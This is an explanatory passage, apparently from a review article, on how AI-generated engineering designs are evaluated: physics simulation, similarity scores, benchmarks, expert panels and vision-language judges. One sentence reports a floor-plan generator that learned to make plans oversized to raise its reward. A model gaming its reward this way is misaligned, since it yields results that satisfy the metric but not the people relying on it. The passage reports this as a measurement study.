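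The agents then revise the design for up to ten rounds. A design succeeds if it passes the geometric checks and its safety factor lies between 2 and 5. The upper limit is there because a part with a much higher safety factor wastes material. The table gives the results for the four models tested. Newer models have since replaced them.

| Model | Program ran | Part could be meshed | Simulation finished | Design outside allowed space |
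|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.4% | 88.2% | 81.3% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.5% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 76.3% | 86.8% | 32.3% |

Nearly all the programs ran, whichever model wrote them, but the share of designs that left the allowed space varied from 8.7% to 85.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's simulation figure is higher than its meshing figure, so the simulation figures probably count only the parts that meshed. If so, only about two-thirds of its attempts produced a stress result.

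To see what the simulation contributed, Berger and colleagues switched off the physical checks and let the agents judge their parts from pictures. With the checks, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) had a safety factor in the target range, compared with 6 of 27 (22.2%) without them. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few designs. Most of the designs that missed the range without simulation were too strong. Between 50% and 80% of each model's designs were overbuilt, and between 0% and 29% were underbuilt. Overbuilt parts are heavier than necessary, so the main benefit of simulation here was to save material.

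Berger and colleagues also measure structural efficiency by dividing the safety factor by the volume. Overbuilt designs can score higher on this ratio. The highest stress in a flat plate under a bending load falls with the square of its thickness, so doubling the thickness quadruples the safety factor but only doubles the volume. For a plate with a safety factor of 3 and a volume of 1, this would raise the ratio from 3 to 6, although the new safety factor of 12 is far above the target range. The ratio is useful only for comparing designs that already meet the target.

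Some of the paper's headline figures are unreliable. The abstract reports a 4.2-fold increase in complexity over earlier methods, the introduction reports a threefold increase, and the average face counts in the discussion (83.1 and 24.2) give a factor of 3.4. More faces also don't make a part better. The paper compares 18.6 seconds for a topology optimisation with 28.7 seconds for its own system, but the second figure covers only one round. The models needed between 2.5 and 6 rounds on average, so a finished design would take roughly one to three minutes. Unlike topology optimisation, though, the system gives the engineer an editable CAD model.

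### When similarity is a useful guide

No list of targets is complete. In the bicycle experiment, a solid steel slab might meet every limit on bending and strength, and only the weight limit would exclude it. Probably no one specified that a frame must leave room for the rider's legs. All existing frames do, so resemblance to them enforces this requirement even if it is unstated. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore kept similarity among their measures to make sure that the models were still generating bicycle frames, and it serves the same purpose for a model that generates pumps.

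Similarity can even correlate with performance. Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation*, looked for easily computed scores that predict how good generated designs are. They used two simulated robots whose body shapes affect how well they perform, so the true score of every design was available. They trained diffusion models on the poorer designs, held back the better ones, and computed the Fréchet distance between the generated designs and the better ones, using features from a network trained to predict a design's score.

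On one robot, called Ant, the result depended on the method used to guide the generator towards high scores. When a second network steered each design towards a higher predicted score during generation, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and true score was −0.90, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a better score. When the generator instead received the desired score as an input, the correlation was +0.16, so Fréchet distance was no help in identifying better designs. On the second robot, Fréchet distance was the best of the five measures when the desired score was given as an input.

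The correlation of −0.90 may also be largely due to the steering. The other measures plotted for that version had correlations between −0.88 and −0.90. The best designs came from the strongest steering, so any score that changed with the strength of the steering would have shown a strong correlation.

Even so, it should help that, unlike in ordinary FID, the reference designs were better than the training designs, so moving towards them meant improving, and the features came from a network trained on performance rather than photographs. TopoDiff had a similar advantage because each SIMP structure was already optimised for the same load. The version of TopoDiff that differed from SIMP in fewer pixels also had the smaller compliance error.

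Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, provide a broader test. EngiBench is a collection of seven design problems, including aerofoils, beams, heat conductors and a power converter, each with a dataset and a simulator. Its similarity score is the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance between generated and existing designs. To measure performance, an optimiser starts from each generated design and improves it step by step. The cumulative optimality gap is

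COG = Σ ( f(xₜ) − f* )

where f(xₜ) is the simulated result after step t, f* is the best known result, and lower results are better. A small total means that the design was good to begin with or quickly became good.

| Problem | Model | Maximum mean discrepancy | Cumulative optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | plain GAN | 0.084 | 0.0026 |
| Heat conduction | GAN given the conditions | 0.368 | 0.0014 |
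| Heat conduction | diffusion model | 0.183 | 0.0064 |
| Optical device | plain GAN | 0.311 | 944 |
| Optical device | GAN given the conditions | 0.900 | 974 |
| Optical device | diffusion model | 0.053 | 919 |

For the optical device, which sends two wavelengths of light to different exits, similarity and performance ranked the models in the same order. For heat conduction, the model whose designs were least like the data came closest to the optimum. It also broke the limit on material least often, but still did so in 75% of its designs, compared with 96% for the plain GAN and 100% for the diffusion model. For beams, the two GANs were close in both similarity and performance, and the diffusion model was worse on both. Because the usefulness of a similarity score can vary between problems, an engineer has to run some simulations to check whether it is a good guide to performance on a given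 one.

The aerofoil results show that a low failure rate needs checking too, because a model can have one while producing little variety. The simulator failed on 30.4% of a plain GAN's aerofoils, mostly because kinks in the outline made them impossible to mesh. It failed on only 3.4% of a diffusion model's aerofoils, but that model kept producing nearly the same shape. A GAN that builds every outline from smooth curves had a failure rate of 1.4%.

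### Where simulation goes wrong

A simulation tests a design only under the loads that somebody enters. A flat bar 60 mm deep and 10 mm thick, set on edge like a floor joist, might have a safety factor of 4 under a vertical load. The same force from the side would produce six times the stress, so the safety factor would drop to 0.67 and the bar would bend permanently. It would also bend 36 times as far. If the load case includes only the vertical force, the bar will pass despite this weakness. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it removes material that isn't needed to carry the listed loads.

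Coarse elements can also produce a false pass. When a wide plate with a small round hole is under tension, the stress beside the hole at a distance r from its centre is

σ = ½ σ₀ (2 + a²/r² + 3a⁴/r⁴)

where a is the radius of the hole and σ₀ is the stress far away from it. At the edge, where r = a, the stress is 3σ₀. An element as wide as the radius that reported only its average stress would give 1.69σ₀. If the material yields at 4σ₀, the true safety factor is 1.33, but the coarse calculation gives 2.37, and the plate would pass a limit of 2. With elements a quarter as wide, the result is 1.68 and the plate fails, as it should.

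In the usual calculation, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner keeps rising as the elements shrink, so a sound part can fail if the mesh is fine enough. Engineers deal with this by rounding the corner in the model or ignoring the stress right next to it. An automatic check based on the single highest stress, like the one in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, can pass a weak part if the mesh is too coarse or fail a sound one because of a sharp corner.

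Fine meshes also require a lot of computation. Woldseth and colleagues estimate that the computation for a two-dimensional analysis grows with the square of the number of elements, so halving the width of the elements, which quadruples their number, multiplies the computation by 16. Most of the networks they reviewed that produce structures directly used fewer than 4,000 elements, and none used more than 26,000, while the largest conventional optimisation used two billion.

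Learned predictors are much faster than simulators, but optimisers readily find the predictors' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true score of 0.5, and a predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-ranked design will have a predicted score of about 0.82, although it is no better than the rest. Searching harder makes the problem worse. The simplest optimisers repeatedly change a design in whichever direction raises the prediction, which can lead to designs unlike any in the predictor's training data. Beckham and colleagues point out that the result is often a poor design with a high predicted score, or one that nobody could make. In a later version of the study, *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, they add that the risk grows as the predictor's training data shrink.

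The power converter in EngiBench, a circuit with 18 components in a fixed arrangement, is a clear example of this. Felten and colleagues carefully tuned networks to predict the circuit's voltage gain and the ripple in its output voltage, then searched for the settings with the best trade-offs between the two. When they ran those settings through a circuit simulator, the results differed sharply from the predictions in all ten runs. The gain varied smoothly and was easier to predict, but the ripple had extreme values that the networks couldn't capture. A network that predicts well on average, like the one that estimated the energy use of apartments, may therefore still mislead an optimiser. It is safer to use the predictor to shortlist designs and then simulate those, which is how Beckham and colleagues obtained their true scores.

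Simulation time is an obstacle for only some problems. On a laptop, EngiBench's simulators take from 0.19 seconds for a beam to 31.6 seconds for a three-dimensional heat conductor. Simulating 50,000 designs, the usual sample for FID, would take under three hours for the beams and 18 days for the heat conductors. But a random sample of 100 designs is enough to estimate a pass rate to within about 10 percentage points, and simulating 100 heat conductors takes less than an hour.

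Training a network to avoid simulation has a cost of its own. Woldseth and colleagues use a break-even number,

τ = C_train / (C_SIMP − C_AI)

where C_train is the cost of preparing the training data, and C_SIMP and C_AI are the costs of solving one problem by the standard method and with the network. If the network needs no simulation and each training example is an optimised structure of the same size, τ is simply the number of examples. The network trained on about 330,000 structures would have to solve more than 330,000 new problems before it saved any time, and it could handle only problems much like the ones it had seen.

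A simulator can also model the physics incorrectly, for instance by treating a glued joint as solid metal. Felten and colleagues acknowledge that such errors pass into any model trained on the results, and that they are hard to measure without physical experiments. EngiBench's problems are also all static and contain no assemblies, so they can't test whether a hinge turns freely or a gear slips under load.

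## Judging whether a design serves its function

A simulation can predict what a design will do, but whether that is good enough depends on who will use the design and what for. Suppose a ramp rises 50 cm over a horizontal distance of 3 m, and a simulation shows that it hardly bends under a heavy load. If a wheelchair and its occupant weigh 100 kg together, holding them on that slope takes a force of about 160 newtons. A motorised delivery cart can easily supply that force, but many wheelchair users couldn't push themselves up. Doubling the ramp's length would halve the force. Software could calculate all this, but only if somebody specified that the ramp was for wheelchair users.

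A platform lift would also raise a wheelchair by 50 cm, although it looks nothing like a ramp. If the reference design is a ramp, even a lift that works well will have a low IoU and a large Chamfer distance, which is a false fail. If the reference is the steep ramp from a loading bay, an exact copy will get a perfect score and still be useless to many wheelchair users.

Even a detailed request leaves room for more than one answer. For *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) recruited ten CAD designers to request changes to existing models, mostly by talking, pointing and drawing on screen. For each of 192 requests, the requester made the change, and so did a second designer who hadn't seen the requester's result. The two versions had an average IoU of 0.76, yet a panel of experts accepted 78% of the second designers' versions and 82% of the requesters' own. The panel rejected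 about a fifth of the work, so some of the differences were mistakes. But an AI system as good as these professionals would also score about 0.76, well short of the 1.0 for a perfect match.

### How people move through a home

Architects can measure one part of a floor plan's function without comparing pictures. Space syntax, which Bill Hillier and Julienne Hanson set out in a 1984 book, studies how a building's layout affects the way people use it. An analyst divides the plan into convex spaces, in which a straight line between any two points stays inside the space, so an L-shaped room counts as at least two. The analyst then links spaces that people can walk between directly and counts the steps from each space to all the others.

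Suppose a home has a living room with doors to the kitchen, the bathroom and the bedroom, and a balcony beyond the bedroom. The other four spaces are 1, 1, 1 and 2 steps from the living room, an average of 1.25. From the bathroom the average is 2. Space syntax calls a space more integrated if it is fewer steps from the rest. For a given number of spaces, Hillier and Hanson's measure is proportional to

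1 / (average number of steps − 1)

so the living room is four times as integrated as the bathroom. If the doors to the kitchen and bedroom opened off the bathroom instead, the two values would swap. A picture of the plan would change by only a few pixels, but everyone would have to walk through the bathroom to get from the kitchen to the living room.

Jiang and colleagues, whose retrained version of HouseDiffusion appeared earlier, applied a related measure to four collections of real homes from 15 countries. Public spaces such as living rooms were the most integrated in all four. The team then compared generated plans with 20,348 eight-room plans from RPLAN, using two distances:

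- The profile distance compares how integrated the public, private, service and outdoor spaces typically are, relative to one another, in the generated and real plans.
- The lead distance starts with the living room's lead in integration over its strongest competitor in each plan. It sorts the leads in both sets, pairs them in order and averages the gaps.

Lower is better for both. Each generator received 5,000 requests for eight-room homes. The last column is the share of requests that produced a measurable plan with all eight rooms, including a living room.

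| Generator | Profile distance | Lead distance | Plans measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatHouseDiffusion | 0.087 | 0.352 | 31.2% |
| FloorplanGAN | 0.094 | 0.434 | 91.5% |
| Graph2Plan | 0.108 | 0.397 | 71.6% |
| HouseDiffusion | 0.111 | 0.413 | 94.5% |
| House-GAN | 0.138 | 0.414 | 36.9% |
| House-GAN++ | 0.161 | 0.529 | 40.7% |
| DiffPlanner | 0.180 | 0.555 | 59.1% |
| CE2EPlan | 0.191 | 0.582 | 66.5% |

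ChatHouseDiffusion ranks first on both distances, but these were measured on less than a third of its attempts, which may have been the easier ones. HouseDiffusion produced a measurable plan almost every time, but the living room's median lead in its plans was 0.28, compared with 0.62 in the real homes.

The team then trained HouseDiffusion further, rewarding it for increasing that lead. The profile distance fell by 27% and the lead distance by 32%, and the median lead rose to 0.40. This came mostly from rearranging rooms. In 131 of 144 sampled pairs of plans where the lead had grown, the new plan had no more links between rooms than the old one. The same training made FID worse.

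However, FID detected a fault that space syntax missed. Without a penalty on floor area, the generator learned to increase its reward by making the plans too large. Halfway through training, its FID was 19.55, compared with 8.91 for a version with a moderate penalty, but the lead distances were almost the same (0.286 and 0.289).

The evidence that people would prefer the new plans is encouraging but limited. An architecture student compared the same 50 pairs as the real-estate designer mentioned earlier, and favoured the retrained version in 28 of the 42 pairs where the student had a clear preference. Together, the two assessors preferred the original in 21 judgements, but its living room had the larger lead in only 9 of those, so they must have been weighing other things too.

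Both distances still compare plans with a reference, in this case apartments in China. Tenants who share a house but live separate lives may want bedrooms off a corridor and only a small common room, but such a plan would score badly. A plan with a living room only one metre wide could score well if the doors were in the right places.

The distances also require doors, which some generators don't draw. GSDiff is one of these, so Jiang and colleagues trained a second program to predict where its doors would be. When they removed the room labels from that program's input, the living room's median lead fell from 0.59 to 0.28, although the walls hadn't changed. Much of the apparent quality of GSDiff's plans therefore came from the program that added the doors.

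### Objects that have to work

A wheelchair can fail in more ways than a floor plan because its parts must hold together and move. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can design such objects. An agent receives an object's name and picture. It chooses parts from a catalogue or makes its own, positions them, and specifies each part's role and material, the joints, and the order of assembly. The 200 test objects include furniture, toy-brick models, mechanical assemblies and complete open-source products such as a 3D printer.

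Twelve scores from 0 to 100 cover whether the object is sound, has the parts and joints it needs, is well designed, and could be built and used. Some still depend on likeness. The shape score, for example, is largely a surface F-score against a reference object.

Others accept a range of designs. To decide which parts an object needs, the team used Wikipedia descriptions and up to twelve real examples. They set the minimum number of each part so that about three-quarters of the examples met it. The assembly test checks whether each part can slide into place without passing through the parts already there, and whether the unfinished object would stay upright.

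The operability score comes closest to measuring function. Each object has a list of capabilities, and each capability has several conditions. For example, a wheelchair can roll only if it has wheels, they are attached, and they turn. To test this, a physics simulator pushes the object sideways for 1.5 seconds with a force equal to 10% of its weight. The object gets full marks for rolling 27.6 cm, about a quarter of the distance it would slide without friction, and no marks if it tips by 15 degrees or more. For a hinge or a slider, the simulator drives the joint towards its limit and measures how far it moves.

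A capability's score is the lowest score among its conditions. If a wheelchair gets 1 for having wheels, 1 for having them attached and 0.2 for rolling, its score for this capability is 0.2. An average would give it 0.73, which is far too high for a wheelchair that hardly moves.

The table shows five of the twelve scores for some of the 30 systems tested.

| System | Connected parts | Looks | Functional parts | Joints | Operability |
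|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8 | 69.3 | 44.9 | 42.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.0 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.7 | 70.7 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.5 | 49.2 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.7 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| Cube3D, with joints added by another program | 69.1 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 3.8 | not scored |

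Cube3D, a shape generator, made the best-looking objects of all 30 systems, but those objects had few of the parts they needed and almost no correct joints. The leading general-purpose models did well on soundness and looks but much worse on operability. The paper's text gives the best operability scores as mid-30s, but no system in its results table scores above 22.1.

A score of 22 is an average over capabilities, not the percentage of objects that work, and one failed condition can reduce a capability to 0. Some conditions are also questionable. A control gets full marks for reach if it is within 70 cm of the user's estimated eye position, so a brake pedal 1.3 m from a driver's eyes would get only 0.57, even if the driver's foot rested on it. Liu and colleagues drop a condition of this kind when the real product scores below 0.5 on it. This removes the worst errors, but the pedal's condition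 would stay because 0.57 is above the cutoff.

The agents also had to guess many of the requirements. The specification for an oven includes a rotating rotisserie spit, which many good ovens lack. When the team added the functional requirements to the prompt, operability rose by 12 points, while three rounds of feedback and revision improved the scores by only about 2%. Agents evidently do better when they know what an object has to do, but the longer prompts and the tests draw on the same Wikipedia descriptions, so part of the gain may come from telling the agents what the tests would check.

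### Asking experts

Where no test exists, researchers often ask people to judge, although the review of urban design by Brama, Dalach and colleagues found that human judgement didn't fully meet that field's needs either. Perrett and colleagues had five CAD experts judge each edited model. Each expert saw the request and seven pictures of the result, then gave two scores from 1 to 7, one for how well the result followed the request and one for the quality of the work. The team accepted an edit if its median score was at least 5 on both scales.

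The five experts' average mark had a reliability of 0.88, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from differences between the edits rather than between the experts. By the usual formula for averaging, that implies a reliability of about 0.59 for a single expert. A study that relies on one engineer's opinion therefore has much weaker evidence than one that uses a panel.

How closely raters agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. In the study by Liu and colleagues, four volunteers from university labs marked generated objects out of 5. Their marks had a correlation of 0.73 for likeness to the intended design and 0.69 for how sensibly the object was divided into parts, but only 0.52 for looks.

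Panels can judge only what they are shown. The experts in *neuralCAD-Edit* saw still images, while the researchers recruited by Mallis and colleagues opened each model in CAD software, where they could rotate and measure it. Neither group held the part or tried to use it.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models are cheaper than experts and can score thousands of designs. For 100 designs based on real applications, Wang and colleagues render eight exterior images of each generated part and give them to GLM-4.6V. The model scores the part from 0 to 10 on five questions, about its overall, external, functional, extended and detail features, and also scores its geometric similarity to the intended design.

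Of the seven systems, the four that scored highest for similarity scored lowest for functional features. They scored above 8 for similarity but below 4.1 for functional features, while the other three scored about 7 for similarity and between 4.2 and 4.6 for functional features. These averages again leave out the parts that failed to build, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang and colleagues excluded assemblies and hidden mechanisms from this test because pictures of the outside can't show them. If a valve's internal passage is blocked halfway along, all eight pictures can be identical to those of a working valve. The pictures can also miss small errors in size, because an error can be narrower than a pixel. A cross-section would reveal the blocked passage, and a measurement in the CAD file would reveal a hole slightly too narrow for its pin.

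To check the judge, three students with engineering backgrounds marked some of the same designs from the same pictures. Their marks ranked the systems in largely the same order as the judge's, but the paper gives no figure for the agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the judge was right about the inside of a part, since the students couldn't see inside it either.

Xie and Ju (2025), in *Text-to-CadQuery*, compared a similar judge with measurements. Gemini 3 Flash classified pictures of each generated part and its reference by whether they plausibly showed the same design. It accepted 68.0% of the 8,744 parts from their best system, but only 50.1% passed a set of checks on size, volume, position and topology. At least 17.9% of the parts were therefore accepted by the judge but failed a check, even though the checks allowed length errors of up to 5%. For this reason, Xie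 and Ju treat the judge's results as secondary evidence.

Some studies report much closer agreement with people. In *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026), GPT-5 and human experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict in 93.37% of cases. How strong that result is depends on how many designs passed, because some agreement happens by chance. If half passed, kappa would be about 0.87. If only one in ten passed, two judges guessing at that rate would agree 82% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.63.

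Whether a design is accepted can depend more on the judge than on the design. Perrett and colleagues had three models rate the same edits that the experts rated, on the same scales. The table shows the share of edits that each judge accepted.

| Who made the edits | Experts | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human designer | 78% | 45% | 61% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 30% | 49% | 93% |
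| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 19% | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 15% | 53% | 64% |

All three models ranked the human designers first, but they found a much smaller gap between people and AI systems than the experts did. Gemini accepted 93% of GPT-5.2's edits, while the experts accepted 25%. Newer models may be better judges. On this benchmark, though, the similarity of DINOv2 features did fairly well, probably because so many of the AI edits were obviously wrong. It agreed with the experts more than any other automatic score that compared an edit with the requester's own version.

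Automated judges are usually better at ranking systems than at scoring single designs. Liu and colleagues combined two vision-language judges with some geometric measurements and adjusted the results to match human scores. On a separate set of 42 designs, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.77 to 0.94 for the six systems' averages, but only 0.52 to 0.64 for individual designs. An engineer deciding whether to make a particular bracket needs accuracy on individual designs. Narrow questions may improve it. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that models agree best with people when the question is tightly defined and has a yes-or-no answer.

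### Prototypes and use

A physical prototype can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate or ask about. Someone who bolts a printed bracket to a machine may find no room to turn the spanner. Long use reveals more problems, such as bolts working loose or people standing on a chair to reach a shelf. But a prototype tests only what it shares with the final product. A plastic copy of an aluminium bracket can show whether the holes line up, but it is little guide to how much weight the aluminium one will carry.

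Few published evaluations include physical tests. *AIMold* describes printing and trying out a mould, but Liu and colleagues leave physical assembly and functional testing to later work. Their 30 systems and 200 objects make 6,000 designs. If printing and assembling each one took eight hours, a single workshop working nonstop would need about five and a half years, and each new model would require another round. Researchers can repeat a simulated test with little effort, and others can check the result.

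Testing a random sample is more practical, but a small sample can't establish that failures are rare. If 20 randomly chosen prototypes all work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A sample of 20 is much more useful for finding common faults, which engineers can then look for in the remaining designs with simulations or geometric checks.

Buildings are harder still to test, because making a full-size prototype of a home means building the home. The two people who assessed the floor plans for Jiang and colleagues had to imagine living in them. Researchers could instead study people in existing homes with different layouts to find out whether a more accessible living room improves daily life, but they would have to account for differences in size, cost and household.
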